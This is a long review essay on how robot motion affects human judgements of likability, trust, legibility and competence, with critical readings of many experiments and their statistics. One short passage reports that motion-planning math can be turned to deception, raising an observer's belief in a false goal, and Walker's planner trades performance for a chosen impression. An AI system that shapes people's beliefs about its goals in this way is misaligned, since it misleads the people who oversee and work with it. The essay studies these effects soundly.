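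In the smooth version, the arm placed its pieces by following a shallow arc, much as a person's arm would. In the mechanistic version, it reached the same square through a series of short movements at right angles. The researchers worried that people would otherwise see the robot as completely lifeless, so they programmed it to cheat in one game by putting its piece on top of one of the participant's. An extra group played against a single mechanistic arm that never cheated. After the researchers excluded participants with technical problems or missing answers, 42 people remained, with only seven to nine in each of the five groups.

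People liked the robot more when it moved smoothly, whether or not they could see its body. On seven-point scales, likability averaged 4.88 for smooth motion and 3.73 for mechanistic motion. This is the most solid result in the experiment (p = .002).

When people could see the whole robot, they rated its animacy, or how alive it seemed, at 3.71 with smooth motion and 2.27 with mechanistic motion. When they could see only the arm, the type of motion made no difference, and even the mechanistic arm averaged 3.40, well above the whole robot with the same motion. This seems to be more because a roughly human body raised expectations that mechanistic motion disappointed than because smooth motion made the robot seem alive. However, the groups were small, and the difference in motion's effect between the whole robot and the arm narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

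Neither motion nor the visible body affected trustworthiness ratings. This is hard to interpret because the scale measured how honest, fair, reliable and trustworthy the robot was, and everyone in the main comparison had played against a robot that cheated. The lone mechanistic arm averaged 4.50 when it played fairly and 2.32 when it cheated. Cheating may have lowered trust so much that the way the arm moved could make little difference.

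The smooth arm was also quicker and took a more direct route. Castro-González and colleagues acknowledge that people may have responded to the direct route instead of the lifelike arc. The likability scale included how much fun the games were and whether participants would play again, and ten games against an arm that takes an indirect route to every square are probably tedious. Nobody asked participants whether the robot played well, so the experiment can't show that lifelike motion improved their opinion of its play.

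### The uncanny valley as a limit

People found the most lifelike version, a fully visible robot that moved smoothly, the most unpleasant. Its unpleasantness rating averaged 2.67, compared with 1.47 for a fully visible robot that moved mechanistically. When a curtain hid part of the robot, the type of motion made no difference to this rating.

Castro-González and colleagues suggest that this could be a new form of the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to a machine as it becomes more human-like, until it starts to seem strange and disturbing. A simpler explanation is that Baxter is large, at 1.77 metres tall and 138 kilograms, and moved faster in the smooth version. Either way, the effect limited the benefit of lifelike motion without cancelling it. The score was still low, at 2.67 out of 7, and people liked the smooth robot more than the mechanistic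 one.

Evidence from virtual characters also suggests that a character's body affects how people perceive its motion, though less than the motion itself does. In *Reality Check* (2026), people rated the human-likeness of gestures performed by different avatars. The effect size (partial eta squared, on a scale from 0 to 1) was .556 for motion and .136 for particular combinations of avatar and motion.

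### Expressive gestures from a desk lamp

A robot doesn't need a human body to benefit from expressive motion. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, a project at Apple, built a robotic desk lamp with a jointed arm, inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* They describe the aim of its movement as making this sum as large as possible:

F + γE

F is functional utility, which counts the time steps the lamp spends in its goal state, such as lighting the right page. E is expressive utility, which adds up how well the movement conveys attention, intention, attitude or emotion. The constant γ sets how much expression matters.

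Suppose the lamp gets seven time steps at the page if it goes straight there, but only five if it glances at the reader on the way. The glance lowers F by two points, so it is worth making only if it adds more than two points to γE. If γ is zero, the lamp should always go straight to the page. In the experiment, roboticists and animators designed the movements by hand, so the formula describes their aim, not a program the lamp ran.

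Hu and colleagues showed 21 people, recruited within the company, videos of the lamp doing six tasks, each in an expressive and a purely functional version. Participants rated each video from 0 to 100 on six measures: engagement, intelligence, human-likeness, character, sense of connection and willingness to interact. Across the six measures, the expressive lamp averaged 56.2 and the functional lamp 28.8.

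The difference is large, but perceived intelligence contributed relatively little to it. Hu and colleagues compared the measures by their t-values, which express a difference relative to the scatter in the ratings. By this measure, expressive motion had the most effect on the lamp's perceived character (10.58) and the least on its perceived intelligence (5.22), though the intelligence result was still statistically reliable across the six tasks combined.

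The gap also depended on the task. In the three social tasks, where the lamp chatted, played music or reminded someone to drink water, the expressive version scored reliably higher on every measure. In the three practical tasks, where the lamp lit an object for a photograph, projected instructions or reported that it couldn't reach a requested position, the two versions didn't differ reliably in perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact.

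Hu and colleagues expected expression to matter more in social tasks, and they may be right, but the videos differed in more than expression. In the music task, the functional lamp stayed still while the expressive one danced, so the comparison was between moving and not moving. In the water task, the functional lamp only pointed at the cup, while the expressive one pushed it towards the person, which is arguably a better way to do the job. The practical tasks come closer to changing only the motion and keeping the outcome the same, and there the expressive lamp's advantage in perceived intelligence was too small for the experiment to detect.

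The statistics probably overstate how certain the overall result is. Each version received 756 ratings (21 people, six tasks and six measures), and the reported t-value of 19.85 is roughly what those ratings would give if each came from a different person. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so they carry less information than ratings from 756 people would. A 27-point gap would still be hard to explain by chance, but 21 people from one company are a narrow sample. Older participants liked the expressive lamp less, and one participant warned that its gestures slowed the task and that their novelty would soon wear off.

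### Trust can rise without better performance

A gesture can also affect trust because of what it communicates. DeSteno et al. (2012) used a robot to control human-like movements precisely and found that particular cues changed how trustworthy people thought it was and how they behaved in an exchange with it. Looking more human may not have the same effect. In *Humans vs. Robots*, people saw pointing gestures from a human hand and two robotic agents. They rated the human hand as more human-like, but human-likeness didn't predict trust once the researchers controlled for other perceived qualities. That experiment varied how the hand looked, not how it moved.

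One study tested motion more directly, using a shell game on a computer screen. An animated version of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, watched two cups being shuffled while 40 people tried to guess which one hid a ball. The robot moved in a human-like way for half of the people and jerkily for the other half. In some rounds it nodded or applauded after a correct guess, in others it shook its head or punched the table after a wrong one, and in the rest it didn't react.

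Participants rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100 after each block of 20 guesses. The human-like version averaged 71.6 and the jerky version 60.1. Nearly all of this gap came from the blocks where the robot did not react to guesses, in which the human-like version averaged 70.5 and the jerky version 37.6. When the robot did react, such as by clapping, its style of movement made no reliable difference to trust.

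A longer questionnaire at the end asked about the robot's capability, reliability, sincerity and ethics. Scores for the two versions didn't differ reliably. The robot's only job was to watch and react, so people saw little evidence of its ability that they could misjudge. Its motion didn't reliably affect how accurately people guessed, either, though they took about 0.07 seconds longer to answer when it moved like a human.

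In *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and task success. They asked 37 passers-by in a university atrium to guide Cozmo, a small wheeled robot, through a maze. Cozmo could detect walls that the person couldn't see, and the person could see fire hazards that Cozmo couldn't detect. After each move, Cozmo suggested the next one on its screen, using either cartoon eyes or icons. The displays were animated for one group and still for the other. The experiment varied what was on the robot's screen, not how its body moved.

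People who saw the animated displays reported more satisfaction and more trust, with trust averaging 7.9 on an 11-point scale compared with 6.1 for still displays. But the completion rate was highest with still eyes, at 70.6%, followed by animated eyes at 68.4%, still icons at 56.3% and animated icons at 50%.

The lead for still eyes is tiny. Those percentages fit 12 successes in 17 attempts and 13 in 19, so one run with a different outcome could have reversed the order. Animation seems to have raised trust with no sign of raising success, but the difference is too small to conclude that it made people worse at the task. People's ratings of how well they understood the displays also had no reliable correlation with how accurately they could explain them afterwards.

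### Human-likeness and success in video games

Robot experiments rarely have the same people judge both whether a robot looked human and whether it succeeded. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) observes that evaluations of humanoid robots still focus on task completion. Experiments on expressive motion tend to measure people's impressions instead.

Video game studies offer more evidence, though many also ask only about human-likeness. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built an agent to navigate a game, and judges couldn't reliably tell videos of it from videos of a human player. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) proposes training models to predict such judgements, because collecting them from people is slow. These methods measure whether an agent moves like a person, so a high score isn't evidence that it reached the right place.

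The most useful data come from Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,049 comparisons of agents attempting four tasks: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, penning a pair of farm animals, and building a house to match a village. For each pair of videos, an online worker said which player did better overall and why. The worker then answered questions about what each player had achieved and how the two compared in particular respects, including which seemed more human-like.

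At the extremes, human-likeness and success go together. Two human experts ranked highest overall, scoring 2.43 and 2.17, while the best program scored 0.73. No program beat them on any specific question, including human-likeness. An agent that acted at random scored −1.35, the lowest of the six agents the researchers examined closely.

This agreement doesn't show that looking human makes people think an agent succeeded. The humans were much better at the tasks, so looking human was a good indicator of success in these videos. The same worker also answered all the questions about a pair, so their answer to one question may have influenced the others (a halo effect).

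The best program, GoUp, made waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human players, but did much worse on the other questions about that task, such as whether it chose a good location and took a good photograph. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at searching likely areas but struggled to find caves. Judges apparently gave it credit for what it did well in each task despite its failures, which suggests that people can distinguish how an agent behaves from what it achieves, at least when asked about them separately.

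Programs that imitated people did not reliably rank high. UniTeam, which finds a similar moment in recordings of human players and copies what the player did next, scored only 0.13. A simpler program trained to imitate human players scored −0.32. GoUp, which scored higher than both, follows steps that its designers wrote for each task.

Averages for each agent don't show how often a judge picked the same player as both better and more human-like. The individual answers are public, so researchers could count this and could limit the count to pairs in which both players had made a waterfall or found a cave. If judges still tended to call the more human-like player better, success alone couldn't explain the agreement. But the judges might be rewarding a nicer photograph or a shorter search, so researchers would also need to account for the answers on those points before attributing the remaining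 preference to human-like behaviour.

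## Do robots get credit for looking as if they have a goal?

An object can seem purposeful without looking or moving like a person. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment in which people watched a short animated film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters with intentions, such as to chase or escape.

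We can't tell from the film which features of the motion gave this impression, because the shapes changed speed, changed direction and touched one another. One plausible cue is efficiency. According to the principle of rational action, a theory from developmental psychology, people expect anyone with a goal to take an efficient route to it, so they look for the goal that would make a movement efficient. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) cites evidence that people apply this principle to robots too, including a study in which infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a humanoid robot's motion.

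An onlooker may feel that a robot has a goal without being able to tell what the goal is, so motion can look purposeful without being legible. Most experiments have tested legibility because experimenters can check whether people named the right goal.

### Legibility and predictability

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legible motion and predictable motion can conflict. Legible motion reveals the goal early, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Similarly, people use their usual scrawl in a diary but write more clearly in a note for someone else.

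*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard example of an arm reaching for one of two targets that are close together. A straight reach is efficient and therefore predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either target. If the arm curves away from the wrong target, it takes a longer route but shows its goal sooner.

To put numbers on this, Dragan and Srinivasa give every path a cost C, which might be its length or its squared speed added up over time. As in Zhou's model of pauses, costly movements seem exponentially less likely to the observer, so the predictability score is

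predictability = e^(−C)

To guess the goal from an unfinished movement, the observer asks how well each goal would explain it:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−[cost so far + V(now, G)]) / e^(−V(start, G))

P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved, and V is the lowest cost of getting to G from a given place. ∝ means that the results must still be scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The formula compares the lowest cost of reaching G through the observed path with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. If the observed path would be a wasteful way to reach G, G is probably not the goal.

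Suppose there are two equally likely goals, each with a path cost of 1.0 from the start, and the robot has used 0.5. If it has taken a direct path, the remaining cost is 0.5 to the true goal and 0.7 to the other, for totals of 1.0 and 1.2. The true goal's score is e^(−1.0)/e^(−1.0) = 1, and the other's is e^(−1.2)/e^(−1.0) = 0.82. The true goal's probability is 1/1.82, or 0.55.

On an exaggerated path, the robot has also used 0.5 but still has 0.6 to go to the true goal and 0.9 to the other. The two results are now 0.90 and 0.67, which gives the true goal a probability of 0.57. The whole movement totals 1.1 instead of 1.0, so its predictability falls from 0.37 to 0.33. The detour leaves the robot further from both goals than the direct path would, but it lowers the result for the wrong goal more.

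The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight f(t) is T − t, the time remaining in a movement that lasts T. With that weight, the first half of the movement counts for three-quarters of the score. If the true goal's probability is 0.9 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, the score is 0.83. Reversing the order lowers the score to 0.68, although the unweighted average is 0.75 in both cases.

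### Testing the model on viewers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reach for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A correct answer scored more the earlier it came, and a wrong answer scored zero. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was reliable, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The legibility formula had also given a small predicted difference for HERB, with scores of 0.67 for the legible path and 0.63 for the predictable one.

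Other participants drew the movement they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable movements scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, all five imagined something different. One expected its big hand to knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support. The formulas need a single cost function that describes what observers expect, and for an unfamiliar machine there may be no such function.

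A further experiment used only the moving point, so the shape of its path was the main cue to its goal. With two goals, the formula's legibility score can keep rising as the path swings further out, even when the detour has become absurd. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the path's cost and tested seven limits with 297 people. Viewers recognised the goal sooner as the limit rose to 40, but higher limits brought no further improvement.

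Ninety people then saw the first half of a path and said where they thought the point was going. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident and less accurate than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and they more often suspected that the point was heading for neither goal. Exaggeration helped only while viewers could still see the path as a reasonable way to reach a goal.

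These experiments isolate the effect of the robot's path well, but they measure whether people recognised a goal, not whether they thought better of the robot. The researchers also slowed the videos down, so viewers had more time to interpret small differences in direction than they would beside a real arm.

### Making tea with a robot

A robot that shows its goal early could be more useful to work with, because its partner can start sooner. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) by having 18 people fill tea orders with the robot HERB. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot, with legible, predictable or merely functional motion. Functional motion reached the cup without a collision but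 could twist and turn on the way. All the movements took the same time, and the robot fetched its cup in every version.

The main comparison used an order in which the two possible cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and were slowest by far with functional motion. However, the difference in total time between legible and predictable motion was not statistically significant (p = .27). Some people guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved.

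Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, summarises this work as showing that predictability and legibility increase task performance. This is true compared with functional motion, since both kinds of planned motion shortened the task. It is less clear that a team gains anything from making already predictable motion legible.

The ratings followed the same pattern, with functional motion scoring reliably lower than both other kinds on fluency, trust, safety and capability. Legible motion tended to score above predictable motion, but none of those differences was reliable. But when people had to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred legible motion overall, and it did better than predictable motion on a combined measure of which version was fastest, easiest and most preferred.

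Even these results don't show that people mistook clear motion for skill. Legible motion helped them find the cup, so they had good reason to prefer it. The functional version was also an especially bad example of its kind, because the researchers chose the least legible path from a small set produced by a partly random planner. Its low ratings could reflect its odd postures and indirect route as well as its unclear goal.

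### Seeing purpose in random motion

In the functional motion, the arm followed a partly random route to a cup that the experimenters had chosen beforehand. Some participants still saw purposes that the robot didn't have. They said it was searching before it chose, had its own agenda, or had tricked them. A couple of people rated this version the most intelligent of the three, and one preferred it overall.

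This is the clearest case in these experiments of a robot getting credit for a purpose it didn't have. But it was rare, and on average people rated the functional robot least capable. Seeming to have a purpose doesn't always help a robot either. Someone who thinks a robot is playing tricks may find it clever but won't want to make tea with it.

People also seem to have judged the motion by how well the work had gone, which is the reverse of judging the outcome by the motion. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, and some called it direct or efficient, although it took the longer route. Some wrongly said that the predictable arm had started towards the other cup.

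Dragan and colleagues suspected that this happened because the job depended on guessing the cup. They showed online videos of both movements to 16 people who had no job to do, and in about 70% of the choices, people said the predictable movement was the one they had expected. The reported p-value of .025 fits 22 choices out of 32, so each person probably chose twice. If so, the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because two answers from the same person aren't independent.

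### Does legibility make people comfortable?

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. Howell, Kolb and colleagues found no such benefit for comfort in *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023). They recruited 40 students who had never worked around physical robots. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts at a table while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table, and rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after each of 12 rounds.

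The arm moved either straight to its block or first into line with the block's column, a path the researchers considered more legible. The choice of path made no reliable difference to students' average comfort (p = .57), and neither did the arm's speed (p = .99). Students were much more comfortable when the arm stayed mostly outside the area where their hands were working. Comfort usually changed little from one round to the next, whatever the motion.

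With 20 people for each kind of motion, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also designed the legible paths by hand and didn't report checking whether people found them easier to read. The most important difference from the tea experiment is probably the job. A screen showed the students which bolt to work on, so knowing the robot's target only helped them keep out of its way.

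### Which goal does the other person need to know?

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports a hallway experiment with 45 people. When a person and a robot approach each other in a hallway, the robot's destination is obvious because it must be going to the other end, but the person needs to know which side it will pass on. In the experiment, a robot that signalled its passing side seemed more competent than one that signalled its destination. People also walked more smoothly around it and found the encounter less demanding.

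The robot probably deserved the higher competence rating. Passing people without getting in their way is part of the task of moving through a hallway, so signalling the right thing improved the robot's performance as well as its appearance. The same signal might have no practical value for a robot working alone.

Legible motion communicates little to an observer who isn't paying attention. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the observer's formula by a number λ. In the two-goal example above, a λ of 0.1 would represent a very attentive observer, and the exaggerated path would raise the true goal's probability from 0.88 to 0.95. With a λ of 10, both probabilities would be barely above 0.5, so exaggerating the path would make almost no difference.

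In a second experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently show the benefit. People can react to a robot's motion without giving the robot credit afterwards, so ratings can understate how much legible motion helps them. Ratings can also overstate how much the motion helps with the task.

### Planning a path to change what people think

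Legibility is about a specific goal, but people also draw broader conclusions about a robot's character from its path. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, studied this with a simulated robot vacuum cleaner cleaning a bedroom. In the early studies, 115 people watched from above as it followed different paths, then rated it on a list of adjectives. Their ratings fell into three groups: competence (such as "efficient", "reliable" and "focused"), brokenness (such as "lost" and "clumsy") and curiosity (such as "curious" and "investigative").

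Walker described each path by 11 features, such as how much of the bedroom it covered, how often it crossed its own track and how often it made U-shaped turns. A model trained on 671 sets of ratings predicted the range of judgements a path would receive. It predicted a range because people disagreed. For example, an extra lap of the bedroom can look thorough to one person and confused to another.

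The planner searched for a path that would solve this problem:

minimise D(predicted ratings, desired ratings), subject to task cost ≤ w

D measures how far apart the two distributions of ratings are, and w is the maximum cost allowed for the path. The cost included penalties for going over the same floor twice, running into small obstacles and leaving parts of the bedroom uncleaned. If the best path had a cost of 20 and w was four times that, the planner could use any path with a cost of up to 80. A designer could therefore set w to decide how much performance to give up to create an impression.

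In two experiments, 144 people rated paths that the planner had designed to make the robot look competent, broken or curious, with path costs limited to one, two, four or twelve times the lowest cost. The planner could easily make the robot look broken, because a higher limit let it do the job worse. As the limit rose, the robot left more of the bedroom uncleaned and eventually went round in circles near its starting point, and people rated it as more broken. Their ratings reflected a real decline in its cleaning, not just the look of its motion.

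The attempt to make the vacuum look competent backfired. The planner had it go over the bedroom repeatedly and then clean other parts of the house, and competence ratings fell as it did more of this. Most people picked the path with the least extra movement as the most competent. Some complained about wasted movement in the wrong room, while a minority admired the robot for cleaning more of the house. Curiosity ratings didn't reliably change as the limit on extra movement rose, although most people picked one of the two paths with the most extra movement when asked which robot looked most curious.

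Walker suggests that the most efficient path may have made the others look wasteful by comparison, since everyone saw all four. That seems likely, but people also had a good reason to prefer the efficient path. They knew the task was to clean the bedroom, and efficiency was one of the qualities in the competence score. The planner was built on the mistaken assumption that more visible effort would impress people even when they could see it was unnecessary.

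Another experiment in the thesis shows that a robot can lose credit by appearing to have a goal of its own. People rated a robot that interrupted its assigned task to explore as more curious than one that kept to its task (3.98 out of 5, compared with 2.80), but less competent (3.42, compared with 4.36). Explaining that the detour was useful raised the competence rating to 3.76, recovering about a third of the loss. Raters seem to give credit only for pursuing the goal they have in mind.

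### A visible goal is not a completed task

A robot's path can show what it is trying to do, but not whether it succeeds. The legibility formula doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, because it assumes that every path ends at its goal. An arm could curve clearly towards the left-hand cup, score very well for legibility until the last moment, and then fail to grasp the cup. In *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang (2019) designs motions that show what a robot is trying to do when it can't complete the task.

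The goal a robot appears to have isn't always good evidence of its actual goal. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception. A planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to the true goal can also raise the probability of a false one.

When viewers can't see the outcome, how well a robot's apparent goal predicts success depends on why the robot tends to fail. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded attempts succeed, and 30 of the 40 failures happen because the robot goes for the wrong cup. The robot then heads for the right cup in 70 attempts and succeeds in 60 of them, so a viewer who sees it head for the right cup can raise their estimate of the chance of success from 60% to 86%. If only 5 of the failures involve the wrong cup and the rest are fumbled grasps, the estimate rises only to 63%.

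None of these experiments asked people whether the robot had completed its task and then checked their answers against a fixed criterion. Dragan and Srinivasa's video studies measured whether people recognised the robot's intention. The tea experiment also measured recognition, but its total task time measured achievement, and the advantage of legible over predictable motion became unreliable on that measure. Howell and colleagues measured comfort and how people moved, while Goyal and colleagues measured impressions and how smoothly people walked. Walker's planner calculated how well each path cleaned the bedroom, but the participants rated the robot's character.

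They therefore leave open whether a visible goal makes people overlook a failure. It could instead help raters notice a failure when they don't know what the robot was supposed to do. If an arm reaches ambiguously between two cups and comes back with the wrong one, they may well count it as a success. If it first swings clearly towards the left-hand cup and then returns with the right-hand one, the mistake is much easier to see.

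## Does good-looking motion still help when people see the robot fail?

Most of the robots described so far did what the experimenters wanted. To find out whether attractive motion protects a robot's reputation, experimenters have to let people watch it fail. Ideally, they would also vary motion and outcome separately, so that some robots move well and fail while others move badly and succeed. Few experiments have come close to this. In the one that came closest, smooth motion seems to have raised people's trust in a robot that made few mistakes and lowered their trust in one that made many.

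### A card game in virtual reality

In *A Shaky Foundation for Trust*, van den Brule (2010) had students at Radboud University Nijmegen play a card game in virtual reality. Each student wore a headset and faced a humanoid robot across a table. In every round a card appeared on the table, and each player had to make the gesture shown on their own side of it, either arms up or arms wide. If the two gestures matched, the student had to touch the card. If they differed, the robot had to pick it up. The robot followed a script that sometimes made it give the wrong gesture, so that the wrong player took the card.

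The students couldn't see the robot's side of the card, but they could easily tell when it failed because a happy or sad sound followed every round and the robot acted pleased or sad.

In the 60-round game, the good robot got 90% of rounds right and the bad one 70%, or 6 and 18 mistakes if the percentages cover the whole game. Neither robot made mistakes in the first ten rounds, so that students could learn to trust it. The smooth robot always moved fluently, while the shaky robot's arms and body trembled by a degree or two in 30% of rounds. Each student played with only one of the four combinations of accuracy and movement, then rated 15 statements about trust on a seven-point scale.

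### Additive or consistent?

Van den Brule considered two ways people might combine a robot's style with its performance. In an additive model, each contributes separately, so a robot that moves smoothly gets the same bonus whether it performs well or badly. In a consistency model, people trust a robot most when its style matches its performance. A con man dressed as a respectable businessman is an example of a mismatch.

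One equation can describe both models:

trust = m + aP + bS + cPS

Here m is the average trust score. P is +1 for good performance and −1 for bad, and S is +1 for smooth motion and −1 for shaky, so PS is +1 when style and performance match and −1 when they don't. In the additive model, c is zero, and going from shaky to smooth motion always changes trust by 2b. In a pure consistency model, a and b are zero and c is positive.

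Anyone correcting ratings for style can subtract the same amount from every smooth robot's score if the additive model is right. If the consistency model is right, that correction would penalise bad robots twice, because smoothness has already lowered their scores.

The students' average trust scores were:

| | Good performance (90% correct) | Bad performance (70% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth motion | 5.24 | 4.29 |
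| Shaky motion | 4.28 as printed, probably 4.77 | 4.97 |

The 4.28 is almost certainly a misprint. Nine of the 15 statements concern the robot's reliability, competence and understandability, and the other six concern faith in the robot and attachment to it. The thesis gives a separate average for each set. Weighting these two averages by the number of statements reproduces the other three totals to two decimal places, but gives 4.77 for the shaky robot with good performance. That figure also fits the reported average of 4.98 for all the robots that performed well, which would be about 4.76 if 4.28 were correct.

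The statistics for the interaction (how much the effect of style depends on performance) are also inconsistent. The thesis reports F(1,45) = 6.04 and a partial eta squared of .20, but that F value corresponds to a partial eta squared of about .12. The F value is probably the wrong one, because if the correct average is 4.77 and the groups were about equal in size, F should be between 11 and 12, which fits both .20 and the reported p-value of less than .005. The "standard errors" that the thesis reports for these averages, which range from 0.49 to 0.67, must be standard deviations. With about 12 people per group, standard errors that large would make the reported differences indistinguishable from chance.

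With the corrected average, the equation becomes

trust = 4.82 + 0.19P − 0.05S + 0.29PS

Style made almost no difference to trust on average, but its effect depended strongly on performance. Smooth motion raised trust in the good robot by 0.47 points and lowered it in the bad robot by 0.68, which is inconsistent with an additive model. Performance also had its own effect, which is inconsistent with a pure consistency model. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) likewise reports that competence strongly influenced people's trust in robots, including their willingness to delegate tasks.

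The consistency model also predicts that a shaky robot should lose trust by performing well, but the corrected figures show a drop of only 0.20, which the thesis doesn't mark as statistically reliable. Performance may instead have mattered a lot when the robot moved smoothly and hardly at all when it trembled.

### Why smoothness might hurt a bad robot

Van den Brule proposes that people use a robot's style to estimate its competence. When the estimate is right, they feel able to predict what the robot will do, so they trust it. The thesis compares this with a study in which teachers judged the intelligence of children with a cleft palate. Among children with high IQ scores, teachers gave higher ratings to those with a more typical appearance, but among children with low scores, they gave higher ratings to those with more noticeable disfigurement. A simple halo effect would have favoured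 the children with a more typical appearance in both groups.

Disappointment could explain the robot result just as well. A smooth robot looks competent, so its mistakes surprise people, while trembling prepares them for mistakes. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask people what they expected of the robot both before and after its first mistake, but the students answered the questionnaire only once, at the end. The thesis also doesn't describe the trembling as a sign of which rounds would go wrong. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, later tested gestures that did predict poor performance.

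Both explanations could hold even if the students judged the robot's success accurately, and the experiment can't show whether they did. Trusting a robot is different from judging how well it did, and none of the 15 statements was about how many rounds it had got right. Some were about whether it behaved reliably or seemed to know what to do, and others were about whether the student felt a bond with it or enjoyed making decisions with it. A student could accurately remember hearing 18 sad sounds and still trust a trembling robot more than a smooth one with the same record.

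The size of the interaction is also uncertain. The main analysis included only 49 of the 74 participants, all Dutch. Most of the others were German students, who seemed to have trouble with the Dutch questionnaire. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them, but van den Brule decided to do so after seeing that they answered differently. An analysis of 68 people, including the foreign students, still showed an interaction, but partial eta squared fell to .06. In this analysis, smoothness lowered the bad robot's score by 0.42 points and raised the good robot's by about 0.29.

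The trackers on the students' headsets recorded a similar pattern in how the students moved, though it is hard to interpret. Students who trusted the robot more tended to start each round further away from it (a correlation of .35), although people usually stand closer to friends than to acquaintances. The average starting distances for the four groups differed by at most 16 centimetres. Van den Brule hoped that robots could one day use such measurements to estimate how much people trust them, but it would be unwise to treat greater distance as a sign of trust on this evidence.

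### An effect on film but not in virtual reality

Later work from the same group makes the 2010 result less secure. *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), another thesis, summarises two rounds of experiments on smooth and trembling robots, which van den Brule's group had by then submitted for publication. Motion had a main effect on trust when people watched films of the robot, but no effect when they met it in virtual reality. These are presumably the experiments that van den Brule, Dotsch and colleagues (2014) published in *Do Robot Performance and Behavioral Style affect Human Trust?*

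A main effect is a difference that remains after averaging over the other conditions, such as good and bad performance. The film result therefore fits the additive model, while the card game fits the consistency model better. The card game had no main effect of style because style hurt the bad robot as much as it helped the good one, so the lack of a main effect in the later virtual-reality experiment doesn't contradict it. But if the interaction was also missing from that experiment, there is less reason to believe the interaction is real.

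The 2013 thesis tested whether a longer task makes the effect of motion disappear. A participant and a virtual robot picked brown balls off a conveyor belt and let the other colours pass. The participant aimed for the highest combined score and could prevent a penalty by correcting the robot's mistakes. Trust didn't differ reliably among the four conditions, so even the short version showed no reliable effect of motion.

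*Human-Robot Trust* lists several possible reasons. Motion may not matter, or participants may have been too busy with their own task to notice it. A few late mistakes may also have outweighed their earlier impression of the robot's style when they gave their final ratings.

The explanation about attention is the most worrying one for video ratings. People who rate robots on video have no balls to sort or card to touch, so nothing distracts them from how the robot moves. They may also see a robot only a few times, so they have less evidence of how well it performs to weigh against its style. An effect that appears in films could therefore influence video ratings even if it disappears when people work alongside the robot.

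But Tashiro's small board game experiment suggested the opposite, that timing matters more live than on video. The Nijmegen comparison is also between separate experiments in which people may have done different things. It is safest to treat ratings from films as evidence about film viewers, and to test live partners separately.

### Celebrating success and slumping after failure

*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) tested a different kind of good-looking motion. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made short films of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, trying to do four tasks: open a door, deliver a drink, direct someone into a room, and ask for help plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before reaching for the handle. In some versions it also reacted to the outcome, raising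 its body and rolling away at a lively pace after a success, or sinking down and leaving slowly after a failure.

The 273 online participants each saw the robot succeed at two tasks and fail at two. They watched the beginnings of all four tasks, rating the robot after each one, then watched the four endings and rated it again. Each person saw forethought in all four beginnings or in none, and reactions in all four endings or in none.

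The effects on the seven-point ratings were:

| Rating | Forethought vs none (before the outcome) | Success vs failure | Reaction vs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing | 4.83 vs 4.27 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Approachable | 5.05 vs 4.54 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Competent and intelligent | No reliable effect | 4.74 vs 3.86 | 4.72 vs 3.86 |
| Confident | No reliable effect | 4.68 vs 3.96 | No reliable effect |
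| Safe | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Superior to the viewer | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

Takayama and colleagues averaged competence and intelligence for the endings because the two ratings were so similar. In their discussion, they also say that reactions made the robot look more confident, but in their results they report this effect only for robots that succeeded.

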